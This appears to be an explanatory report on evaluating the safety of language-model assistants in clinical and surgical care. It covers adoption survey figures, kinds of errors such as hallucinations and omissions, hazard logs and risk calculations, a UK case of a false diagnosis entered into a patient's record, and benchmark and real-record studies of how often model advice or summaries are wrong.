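# Language-model assistants in surgery and clinical care: how to judge whether they are safe to use

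## What language-model assistants do in hospitals and how they go wrong

Language-model assistants use large language models to draft documents, summarise records, answer questions or give advice for clinicians. Hospitals use them mostly for paperwork, but increasingly also to suggest diagnoses, propose treatments or estimate the risk of an operation. They hope the assistants will reduce the time clinicians spend at the keyboard. However, an assistant sometimes writes false or incomplete statements as fluently as correct ones, and a busy clinician may approve them for the record or act on them.

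US hospitals have quickly adopted generative AI, software that produces new text or images and includes language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of them were using it, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey run from April to October 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported a share of 31.5% for 2024, but it counted only generative AI inside the electronic health record, the hospital's main patient database. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 share.

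### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "The patient is allergic to", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The first piece of "penicillin" might get a high probability, "latex" a lower one and "Tuesday" a tiny one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

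The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its numbers until its predictions fit what people wrote. A further round of training, on examples and ratings of good answers, makes it follow instructions. In *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review for surgeons, Denham, Wang and colleagues (2026) date the technology's public arrival to OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 in November 2022, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers have replaced those models several times since, and a test of one generation is weak evidence about the next.

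In a hospital product, the software gives the model information about the patient, such as a visit transcript or part of the record, along with an instruction such as "write a discharge summary". The output depends on both the supplied text and the patterns the model learned in training. Where the text is incomplete or unclear, the model can fill the gap from those patterns. For example, notes about heart failure very often mention a diuretic, so the model may write that a patient with heart failure takes one even if this patient does not. The basic procedure does not check the output against the chart, though developers can add such checks or link each statement to its source. The model generates correct and incorrect statements by the same calculation, so fluent wording is a poor guide to accuracy.

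### The main uses, and how common they are

The most common clinical use is the ambient scribe. A phone or microphone records the conversation between clinician and patient, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model reorganizes the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to check and sign. In the 2025 hospital survey, 73% of hospitals reported using an ambient scribe. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records, had adopted one as of June 2025. They counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had installed, or was installing, a scribe from Epic's marketplace.

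Neither figure measures how much clinicians rely on scribes, since a hospital counts as a user whether ten of its doctors have one or all of them do. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes, only 32% of whom used them in over half of their visits. Those who did saved the most time. Denham and colleagues also cite a multicentre study in which burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of starting with a scribe. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes that month may have contributed to the drop, but it is large enough to explain why hospitals are keen on scribes.

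Scribes are also starting to prepare orders. Epic's AI Charting, released in early 2026, uses the conversation to draft the note and queue orders. A transcription error can therefore lead to a mistaken blood test or prescription being queued for a clinician to sign.

Summarising is the second large use. A patient with a long illness may have hundreds of notes, and an assistant condenses them before a visit, at a nursing handover or on discharge. Epic, the developer of a chart-summary feature called Insights, says clinicians use it over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. This count does not measure how often anyone opened the underlying notes to check the summaries. Some products make checking easier. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which was still in testing in January 2026, searches notes, images and scanned documents across the chart and gives answers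 with citations that link to the source.

Assistants also draft messages to patients, a task similar to summarising. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas health system, reports that Epic's software has helped its staff write over 55,000 messages to patients. Clinicians review the drafts before sending them, and starting from a draft saves an average of nine seconds per comment on a test result. This saving is so small that it would disappear if clinicians spent much longer on the review.

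Clinicians also put questions to assistants. Some questions concern the patient's own record; Epic plans an assistant that will respond during the visit to requests such as "how is this patient's blood pressure trending?", as Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* recounts. Others concern medicine in general, and here the growth among doctors has been fastest. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Altogether 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81% also takes in physicians who are unsure which tools their practice offers.)

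| Use | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from a recorded visit | 73% | 28% (visit notes, charts and billing codes together) |
| Draft messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handover, 26% for transfers of care | 28% |
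| Summaries of research and standards of care | no entry | 39% |
| Decision support or help with diagnosis | 54% (any kind of AI) | 17% (any kind of AI) |

One column shows whether a hospital has a tool anywhere, and the other shows whether a doctor uses it. The questions were also worded differently, but the gap in the first row is still informative.

Advice on diagnosis and treatment is the use with the highest stakes and the least certain figures. The 54% of hospitals with AI for decision support include those using older statistical models, such as sepsis alarms, and the association did not ask physicians what sort of AI helped them with diagnosis. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a survey by the research firm KLAS in which 79% of organisations used ambient speech tools while decision support remained in pilots. That may already be out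 of date, since Abridge (2026), one of the main scribe developers, announced in August 2026 that more than 300 health systems had adopted its decision-support assistant since its launch in April. This is the company's own claim, and a health system that has adopted the assistant may have only a handful of users, but it suggests that note-taking tools are now offering clinical advice too.

Studies have also tested language models in perioperative care, meaning care before, during and after an operation. Denham and colleagues cite work in which models given real patient records accurately predicted admission to intensive care, unplanned hospital admission and death, but were less accurate at predicting quantities such as length of stay. They also judge ChatGPT's recommendations for preventing blood clots after surgery to be reasonably accurate. The hospital survey had no entry for perioperative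 advice, so it doesn't show how many surgeons and anaesthetists ask for it in practice.

### Patient chatbots, imaging software and surgical robots

A chatbot for patients may run on the same model as a clinician's assistant, but nobody with clinical training checks its output before the patient acts on it. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026 and pointed to their "expert-sounding responses", according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which has tools for both clinicians and patients, and Amazon One Medical launched an assistant that uses the patient's medical record.

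In the 2025 survey, 32% of hospitals also ran chatbots. Some of these handle routine tasks, such as Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, which books appointments and explains bills. The safety argument for a clinician's tool usually depends on the clinician checking it, so evidence about clinicians' tools does not carry over to patients' tools, or vice versa. From here on, this report covers clinicians' tools.

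Image-guidance and robotic systems are even less like language-model assistants. An image-guidance system lines up a scan with the patient's body and shows where the surgeon's instrument is. In most robotic surgery, the surgeon moves the instruments from a console, and the machine scales and steadies those movements. Any AI in these systems is usually a model trained to recognise structures in images or track position, and it outputs an outline or a coordinate. Richwine and colleagues class help with reading medical images, which 55% of hospitals use, as predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, describes predictive AI as machine learning that forecasts outcomes such as readmission, and notes that health care has used it for decades. These systems can also injure people,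 by marking the wrong spot or missing a tumour, but engineers test for those errors with different methods. If a developer added a language model to a surgical robot as a voice interface, both sets of tests would apply.

### The ways assistants fail

In 2026, Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for its doctors and found inaccuracies in all of them, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026). Nine invented content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important mental-health details. These figures count scribes that made each error at least once, so they show that such failures are common across the market, but not how often a doctor using any one scribe would encounter them. Idem Labs sells audits of clinical AI, which gives it a commercial interest in bad news, and its account does not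 identify the models behind the scribes.

Researchers call one kind of failure a *hallucination*, which is content that the model produces without support in its source or in fact. For example, one of the Ontario scribes recorded a referral to therapy that the doctor never made.

An *error of commission* is a wrong or harmful statement or recommendation, as when an assistant proposes a penicillin before surgery for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. Many hallucinations are errors of commission, but an assistant can also make one without inventing anything, for example by accurately copying a drug list that is two years out of date.

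An *error of omission* leaves out something the patient needed, such as a test or a warning. For example, a summary for the anaesthetist might list a patient's operations and allergies but not mention that she takes apixaban, a blood thinner. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary shows that something is missing. A doctor can check a doubtful sentence against the chart, but finding an omission means reading the whole chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

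A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose wording or stated probability gives the reader no reason to doubt it. For example, a surgeon might ask when a patient should stop taking apixaban before a major operation, and the assistant might reply that the patient can take it until the evening before. This advice is dangerous, but it reads like a guideline, much as a correct answer would. Some assistants give a percentage for how likely an answer is to be correct. These percentages help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given at 90% are correct.

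Clinicians can contribute to a failure through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. For example, an anaesthetist who would normally confirm when a patient last took a blood thinner might read in the assistant's summary that the patient stopped it a week ago, and go ahead with a spinal injection without checking. Psychologists use the term specifically for trusting the machine too much, but an observer often cannot tell whether a doctor did that, was short of time or did not know the answer either. *Over-acceptance* is a broader term for accepting a flawed output, whatever the cause, and trials with clinicians can measure it directly.

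Together, these problems could plausibly lead to a death. The summary omits the apixaban, nothing in the text suggests a gap, the anaesthetist does not open the chart, and the spinal injection causes bleeding that compresses the spinal cord or worse. The same omission in a note about a mild rash would probably harm nobody. The right comparison is with doctors working alone, who also misread charts and forget drugs. A hospital that rejects an assistant that would have caught those errors has also harmed patients, though less visibly.

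Hospitals are already making this choice, sometimes with little evidence. In the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with robust local evaluation of their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. This suggests that some of the earliest adopters were not the most careful. For an AI scribe in a low-risk clinic, it may be enough that a clinician reads through its notes and can report mistakes. It is harder to decide what a hospital must show before its clinicians use an assistant where a mistake could kill a patient.

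## Tracing how a wrong answer reaches a patient

Before a hospital tests an assistant, it can work out on paper how the assistant might hurt someone. Engineers call this hazard analysis. It is cheap, and it tells the hospital which numbers its tests will have to supply. A simple version multiplies four quantities:

**harmful events = answers used × share seriously wrong × share not caught × share that cause harm before anyone can reverse them**

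*Answers used* is the number of outputs that clinicians file or act on, such as a signed note or a dose they give. It is easy to forget this number when a supplier quotes an error rate. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) rates the likelihood of an error as "very low", defined as negligible or nearly so, if the error appears in fewer than 1% of notes. But at a rate of 0.9%, a hospital that sends 50,000 discharge letters a year would send 450 containing that error.

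Reviewers need a definition of *seriously wrong* that they can apply consistently. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe developer Tortus AI, class an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Their definition covers omissions, such as a missing penicillin allergy, as well as false statements, but it excludes errors that wouldn't affect care, such as a misspelt street name.

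*Not caught* means that no check catches the error before it affects care. The last quantity, the share that cause harm before anyone can reverse them, depends mostly on the task. For example, nobody can undo an injection, whereas a clinic can correct a wrong follow-up date with a phone call.

Confident wording makes an error less likely to be caught. A wrong dose is just as wrong when the assistant adds "please verify", but the reader is more likely to check it. Clinicians don't have time to check every statement against its source, so they check what looks doubtful, such as a hedge, a gap or an odd phrase. Ben Jeeves, a clinical safety officer at the supplier T-Pro, gives the example of an AI scribe that records a patient as a smoker because he has a chronic cough and is the right age. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) advises clinicians to scrutinise "plausible-sounding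 insertions" for this reason.

Safety methods for medical devices tend to leave this out. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a February 2025 workshop run by the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The participants concluded that current risk frameworks take no account of how well users can detect hallucinations. (The document is a summary of the discussion and not the regulator's formal policy.)

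### A more accurate model can let more errors through

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses 1,000 answers from an assistant, and then 1,000 from its replacement. The replacement is more accurate, but its answers sound so confident that clinicians check them less.

| | Current model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously wrong | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
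| Caught by clinicians | 40 (80% of errors) | 9 (30% of errors) |
| Not caught | 10 | 21 |

The replacement model makes 40% fewer serious errors than the current one, but more than twice as many go uncaught. If one in ten uncaught errors harms a patient, the hospital can expect 1 harmful event with the current model and about 2 with the replacement.

The example assumes that clinicians use both models equally often, that an uncaught error is equally dangerous from either, and that whoever notices an error corrects it. The result depends most on the assumed fall from 80% to 30%, and only trials with clinicians can show whether a real drop is that large.

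A smaller drop in the catch rate would change the result. If clinicians catch more than two-thirds of the replacement's 30 errors, fewer than 10 get through, which makes it safer than the current model. At the original 80% catch rate, only 6 would get through. If clinicians were catching fewer than 40% of the current model's errors, more than 30 were already getting through, so the replacement would be safer even if everyone stopped checking it.

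The catch rate can also fall without anyone becoming careless. Suppose 25 of the current model's 50 errors are blatant, and clinicians catch all of them. The other 25 are plausible, and clinicians catch 15. That gives the 80% in the table. Now suppose the developer removes 20 of the blatant errors and none of the plausible ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the same 10 errors get through, because clinicians were already catching the ones that were removed. A hospital should therefore run the calculation separately for each kind of error and add up the results. Multiplying overall averages will understate the danger if the most harmful errors are also the hardest to spot.

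The hospital also needs the same estimate for clinicians working without the assistant. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people contained an average of one error and four omissions.

### The "Annie" case

In one London case, a staff member noticed the assistant's mistake, but it still reached the patient's record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that a healthy man in his mid-20s who had never had diabetes received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with the disease.

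The false diagnosis came from a summary in his general practitioner's records, labelled as generated by "Annie AI". Annie is an assistant from Anima Health that processes the letters a practice receives from hospitals and elsewhere. According to Anima (2024), Annie summarises each letter and suggests tasks and clinical codes, the standard labels for diagnoses and procedures. Staff then approve the results.

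The summary appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It falsely recorded type 2 diabetes, chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and a list of drugs with doses. It gave the sender's address as a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". This reads like a placeholder, so the model may have written a sample letter instead of summarising a real one, but this is a guess. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions about the incident.

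A person then checked the document. Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke to Nolan for the NHS, said that a medical summariser, who enters the contents of letters into patients' records, had spotted the mistake and started to correct it. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person reviews every document before the practice files it.

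The screening invitation followed, presumably because of the false entry. The man opened it, worried briefly and decided it was an administrative mistake. He happened to have a blood test the next day, and a nurse there questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him.

According to the practice, the reviewer noticed the error but the correction failed during saving, so confident wording was not to blame. Hospitals should estimate their catch rate from what ends up in the record, because a hospital that only asked whether reviewers notice errors would have counted this case as a success.

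Another NHS employee disagreed with Noble's description and told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee's view seems better, because people get distracted in busy offices, and a practice that relies on someone finishing an edit should expect occasional mistakes. But one incident can't show how often they happen.

The promised time savings make thorough checking harder to sustain. Anima said in 2024 that a document could take staff ten minutes or more to process by hand, and that its software could cut this by more than half. It also said that Annie "can't miss anything". Anima (2025) reported in April that one group of practices had cut processing to a quarter of the time, but reminded customers that staff still had to check the work. These figures do not show that staff read less carefully, because much of the saving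 may come from automatic filing and coding, but shorter processing does leave less time for reading.

The man came to little harm, but the same entry could have done more if the nurse had not asked, or if an emergency doctor had read it while he was too ill to correct it. Jeeves, who cites the case, warns that staff can copy a false detail from the record into referral letters, discharge summaries and later notes. Each copy gives the next reader another reason to believe the detail.

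Practices still rely on the same kind of check. In June 2026, Chiddingfold Surgery told patients in *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* that software would suggest codes from hospital letters and that trained staff would review every one. Errors of this kind have also continued. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes getting both drugs and diagnoses wrong.

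### Sorting proposed uses by risk

A hospital can't study every use of an assistant in equal depth, but it can sort them by asking how badly an error could harm a patient, whether staff could undo the harm, how long they would have to notice the error, and whether an independent check exists. The answers below are examples that a hospital would adapt to its own wards.

| Proposed use | Serious harm to plan for | Can staff undo it? | Time to notice | Independent check |
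|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter giving an appointment time | Missed appointment | Usually, by rebooking | Days | Booking system |
| Visit note in a low-risk clinic | Wrong drug at the next visit | Usually, if they find it before then | Days to months | Recording of the visit |
| Discharge letter after surgery | Stroke because a blood thinner was never restarted | No, once the stroke has happened | Days | Drug chart and pharmacist |
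| Chart summary before a spinal injection | Paralysis from bleeding around the spinal cord | Sometimes, with urgent surgery | Minutes to hours | Full chart and the patient |
| Drug dose requested during an operation | Cardiac arrest | No, once the drug is in | Seconds | Printed guideline, if someone has it to hand |

A check is independent if it does not rely on the assistant's output. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of 50 errors, so each misses 10. If they work from separate sources and their misses are unrelated, only about 2 errors should get past both. If the second reviewer reads only the assistant's summary, both will probably miss the same plausible mistakes, and the number could stay close to 10. A pharmacist who compares a discharge letter with the drug chart is therefore a better check than a second doctor who rereads the letter.

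Averaging the answers as scores would be a mistake, because a good score on one question can't make up for a terrible one on another. Ordinary review is enough when the worst harm is minor, but when it is severe, the hospital should require an independent check and enough time to carry it out. If a use has neither, the hospital should redesign it or leave it out.

Some participants in the MHRA workshop proposed a simpler scheme, with "No-Go Areas" where a language model must not work without human oversight, "Caution Zones" for supervised work such as documentation and summarising, and "Safe Zones" for administration, research support and patient engagement. The scheme could help a regulator set priorities quickly, but its categories are too broad for a hospital, because summarising would be in a Caution Zone whether the reader is preparing for a routine visit or about to put a needle near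 the spinal cord.

### Two sample entries in a hazard log

A *hazard log* is a record, kept up to date, of each foreseen way a system could cause harm, with its severity, likelihood and controls. According to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, NHS standards require a hazard log, and a consultation on revising those standards closed in September 2026. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests looking for missing or incorrect information and delayed outputs.

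The severity ratings below follow the NHS scale, whose levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. "Major" includes the death or permanent disability of one patient, and "catastrophic" means the same for several. The team should rate the harm that could reasonably follow, not only what has happened so far. The Annie incident would probably rate as minor, since one patient suffered a brief upset, but a false list of diagnoses and drugs could cause far more serious harm.

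A log normally gives each hazard one row. The two rows here run down the page so that they are easier to read.

| Field | Discharge letter | Drug dose during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Assistant drafts the letter to the patient's general practitioner | Anaesthetist asks for the adrenaline dose for a severe allergic reaction |
| Hazard | Letter omits the instruction to restart apixaban, a blood thinner stopped before surgery | Assistant gives the dose for injection into muscle (500 micrograms) when the anaesthetist is about to inject into a vein (usually 50 micrograms to start) |
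| Possible causes | Restart date appears only in a handwritten note; model leaves it out | Question does not give the route; model picks the commoner dose |
| Possible harm | Stroke within days or weeks | Dangerously high blood pressure or cardiac arrest within minutes |
| Severity | Major | Major |
| Why a reader might miss it | The letter reads as complete | The figure is correct for another route |
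| Existing controls | Doctor reads and signs the letter | Anaesthetist's own knowledge; printed emergency guideline |
| Likelihood of harm with those controls | Medium until tests give a better estimate | Medium until tests give a better estimate |
| Controls to add | Copy the drug list directly from the prescribing system; require a restart date or a reason for stopping; pharmacist compares the letter with the drug chart | Block free-text dose answers; open the hospital's approved guideline page instead |
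| Decision | Test with the added controls | Do not use for generated doses |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer and lead pharmacist | Clinical safety officer and lead anaesthetist |

The row on why a reader might miss the error was added to the usual format to address the workshop's complaint about detection. Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm, so the team has to consider all four quantities in the calculation, not just the model's error rate. "Medium" is a cautious placeholder for the team to replace once it has measured how often the error occurs and how often staff correct it.

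The doctor's signature on the discharge letter is a weak control on its own. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reported a warning that mistakes could be missed if clinicians over-rely on the software and stop checking carefully. The added controls do not depend on the doctor suspecting an error. A drug list copied from the prescribing system bypasses the model, and an empty restart field makes the omission visible.

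The anaesthetist has seconds to act, so a reminder to verify the answer would achieve little. Having the assistant open the approved guideline keeps the quick search but removes the generated number. A developer could instead make the assistant decline to answer when it lacks a reliable source. The MHRA document describes SmartGuideline, a tool that draws its answers from UK clinical guidelines and gives no answer when it finds nothing relevant. In 333 test answers it produced no major hallucinations, but 35 times it wrongly replied that it did not have the information. A refusal is safer than a confident wrong dose because the anaesthetist can see that the answer is missing. It still wastes time during a severe allergic reaction, so the team should log delay as a separate hazard and keep the printed guideline within reach.

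## Measuring how often the assistant is wrong and how badly

A medical model's score on licensing-examination questions, which developers often quote, is weak evidence of how often its advice would be seriously wrong. Examination questions supply the relevant facts and usually a few options, one of them correct, whereas a doctor with a real patient has an incomplete chart and no options to choose from, and needs an answer that includes everything the patient needs. Examinations also tend to give every question the same mark, so a model loses as much for getting an enzyme's name wrong as for missing a fatal drug interaction.

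*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that scores medical advice by the harm it could do, and compares models' results on it with their scores on other benchmarks, including examination questions. A typical benchmark accounted for 53% of the variation in severe errors across all the models, but only 9% among the better half. Some of that drop arises because models with similar scores leave less variation to explain. Still, a hospital will usually be choosing between strong models, and these benchmarks are little help in making that choice.

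### How NOHARM weighs errors by harm

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor asks about a patient and a specialist replies after reading the chart. From 4,356 consultations, physicians picked 149 clear and clinically important ones and changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then checked the cases and the advice. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, such as cardiology and neurology, none of them surgical. Each case also has ten variants with extra or altered details that should not change the advice, which makes 1,100 tasks.

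In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, though it is just as fluent and includes a sensible-looking monitoring plan.

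To score such answers, the team compiled a list of actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions, and physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. The doctor should take an action rated 7 or higher, so leaving it out is an error of omission. The doctor should not take an action rated 3 or lower, so recommending it is an error of commission. Actions rated in between are of uncertain value.

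An error's severity depends on how far the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. Omitting an 8 or recommending a 2 is moderate, and omitting a 7 or recommending a 3 is mild. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree; otherwise it counts as moderate.

A language model compares each answer with the list, and a second model reviews the result. Wu and colleagues checked this grader against 1,410 physician judgements using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

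The simplest result is the share of cases with at least one severe error. The main score combines *recall*, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included, with *precision*, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate. Both use a weight of 1 for mild items, 8 for moderate items and 24 for severe items. The table shows an invented case of a patient with a swollen leg.

| Action | Expert rating | Weight | In the answer? |
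|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day ultrasound to look for a clot | 9 | 24 | No |
| Kidney test before choosing a blood thinner | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Advice on exercise | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Follow-up appointment | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Antibiotics without signs of infection | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Without weights, this answer looks respectable: it includes three of the four appropriate actions, and three of its four recommendations are appropriate, so recall and precision are both 75%. With weights, recall is 10/34, or 29%, and precision is 10/11, or 91%. The combined score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number:

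**2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 44%**

The missing scan accounts for most of the fall. Wu and colleagues chose the weights partly to keep the ranking of models stable, so a weight of 24 does not mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad for patients.

### The results, and the comparison with physicians

The July 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The best system made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a filter that blocked only dangerous recommendations would not prevent.

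For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst model avoided only about a third of that potential harm, and the best system avoided more than 90%.

Older figures still circulate. The December 2025 version tested 31 models on the 100 original cases and reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of them, with omissions making up 76.6% of errors. A later abstract reports 28 models, a maximum of 22.6%, and omissions making up more than 80% of severe errors. The maximum depends on which weak models were tested, so its rise from 22.2% to 24.6% does not mean that models became more dangerous.

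All these rates measure potential harm if a doctor follows the answer and adds nothing to it. The grader often scores an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. The cases are puzzling outpatient problems, and the rates could be quite different on a surgical ward or in a routine clinic, so a hospital shouldn't use 2.9% or 24.6% in its own hazard calculation.

The best models scored well above generalist physicians working without AI. Wu and colleagues had 101 such physicians write plans for the same cases, as part of a randomised trial of AI assistance. The gap may overstate the models' advantage in practice, since a doctor may leave out advice for a hypothetical patient that she would give in person. The scoring list may also favour the way models answer, because language models proposed the actions on it. But the physicians received nearly the same instructions to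 be thorough as the models did, and specialists rated the actions. For this kind of question, a hospital can't assume that doctors without an assistant make fewer serious omissions.

Several of the clinical tools outscored the general models. They also worked well without special instructions, whereas general models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan. AMBOSS, which came first, soon advertised the result in its *Independent benchmark* (2026). Wu and colleagues looked for signs that systems had memorised the cases and found none, but memorisation will become harder to rule out because developers have had access to some of the cases since June 2026. The team tested the models in May and June 2026, so the results don't cover any model released since.

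### Diagnosis from staged cases

Rao, Esmail and Lee (2026), of Mass General Brigham, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases between January and December 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*). The models received each case in stages, much as a doctor learns about a patient, and medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

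Every model tested failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. But once they had the full case, models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*.

2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* defines a failure as any question that the model did not answer fully correctly, so the 80% figure does not mean that four in five suggested diagnoses were wrong. Suppose each question requires ten judgements about which conditions belong on the list, and a model gets each judgement right 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, so it will fail about 80% of the questions.

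Some of those failures could be serious. A patient with a ruptured aorta might be sent home because the list left it out. But leaving out a rare and harmless condition counts as the same failure, so the rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

The study also has a summary score that combines five domains of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that the score is the area of a polygon with one corner for each domain, so a strong domain cannot fully make up for a weak one. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78.

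Rao and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models were not ready for safe deployment. That seems right for a model diagnosing patients on its own. It is less clear for a hospital product because, as *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* notes, the test did not include access to guidelines, calculators or searches of medical sources. The results also concern models from 2025.

### Tests on real patient records

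Staged cases are tidier than real patient records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, chosen to cover a range of complexity and risk. A model checked each patient's drugs for problems and proposed what to do, and an expert clinician graded its work.

The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right response in only 47% of patients. A hospital could reasonably use it to choose which patients a pharmacist should see first, but not to change prescriptions. Most failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances rather than from gaps in drug knowledge. For instance, the model applied a standard guideline where it did not fit. An examination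 would probably miss this weakness. The study used models from 2025 and relied on one clinician's judgement.

The most alarming figures on chart summaries concern Epic's Insights. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated 706 summaries at a seven-hospital system. The tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's available notes. An AI detector split the summaries into individual statements and flagged 11.79% of those statements as hallucinations.

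That would be about seven false facts in a typical summary of 60. Before accepting the figure, a hospital should look at how the researchers checked the detector. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and then ran it on the remaining 671. In the five test summaries, it disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 facts, an agreement rate of 96.95%.

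An agreement of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because if 12% of facts are false, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians 88% of the time. The nine disagreements also make the true hallucination rate uncertain. If the detector behaved the same way elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations.

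Even that range depends on five summaries being enough to measure the detector's error rate. If the 295 facts were independent, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would widen the range to roughly 6% to 18%. But one confusing chart can cause several disagreements, so the facts are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

Studies in which people did the checking found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, in an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians marked 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in model-written notes as hallucinated and found an omission rate of 3.45%. TechTarget reports on a Stanford pilot in which physicians reviewed 100 discharge summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported hallucinations in 2 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25, and rated 88 as having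 no potential for harm.

These studies used different tools and counted different things, and one sentence can contain several facts. The methods probably also explain part of the gap. The Stanford physicians were giving feedback on drafts, not checking 60 facts one by one, so they may have overlooked some errors, and the detector may have flagged harmless rewording. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", which goes further than the evidence, and its account does not include how many could have affected care. The 11.79% is a good reason for a hospital that uses Insights to check a sample by hand, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the tool invents things.

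The 5.8% figure also doesn't show whether the unread notes contained something important, such as the only mention of a blood thinner. Charts contain a lot of repetition, and a tool can leave out most notes on purpose. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego, built on the original GPT-4, that read only discharge summaries and certain doctors' notes.

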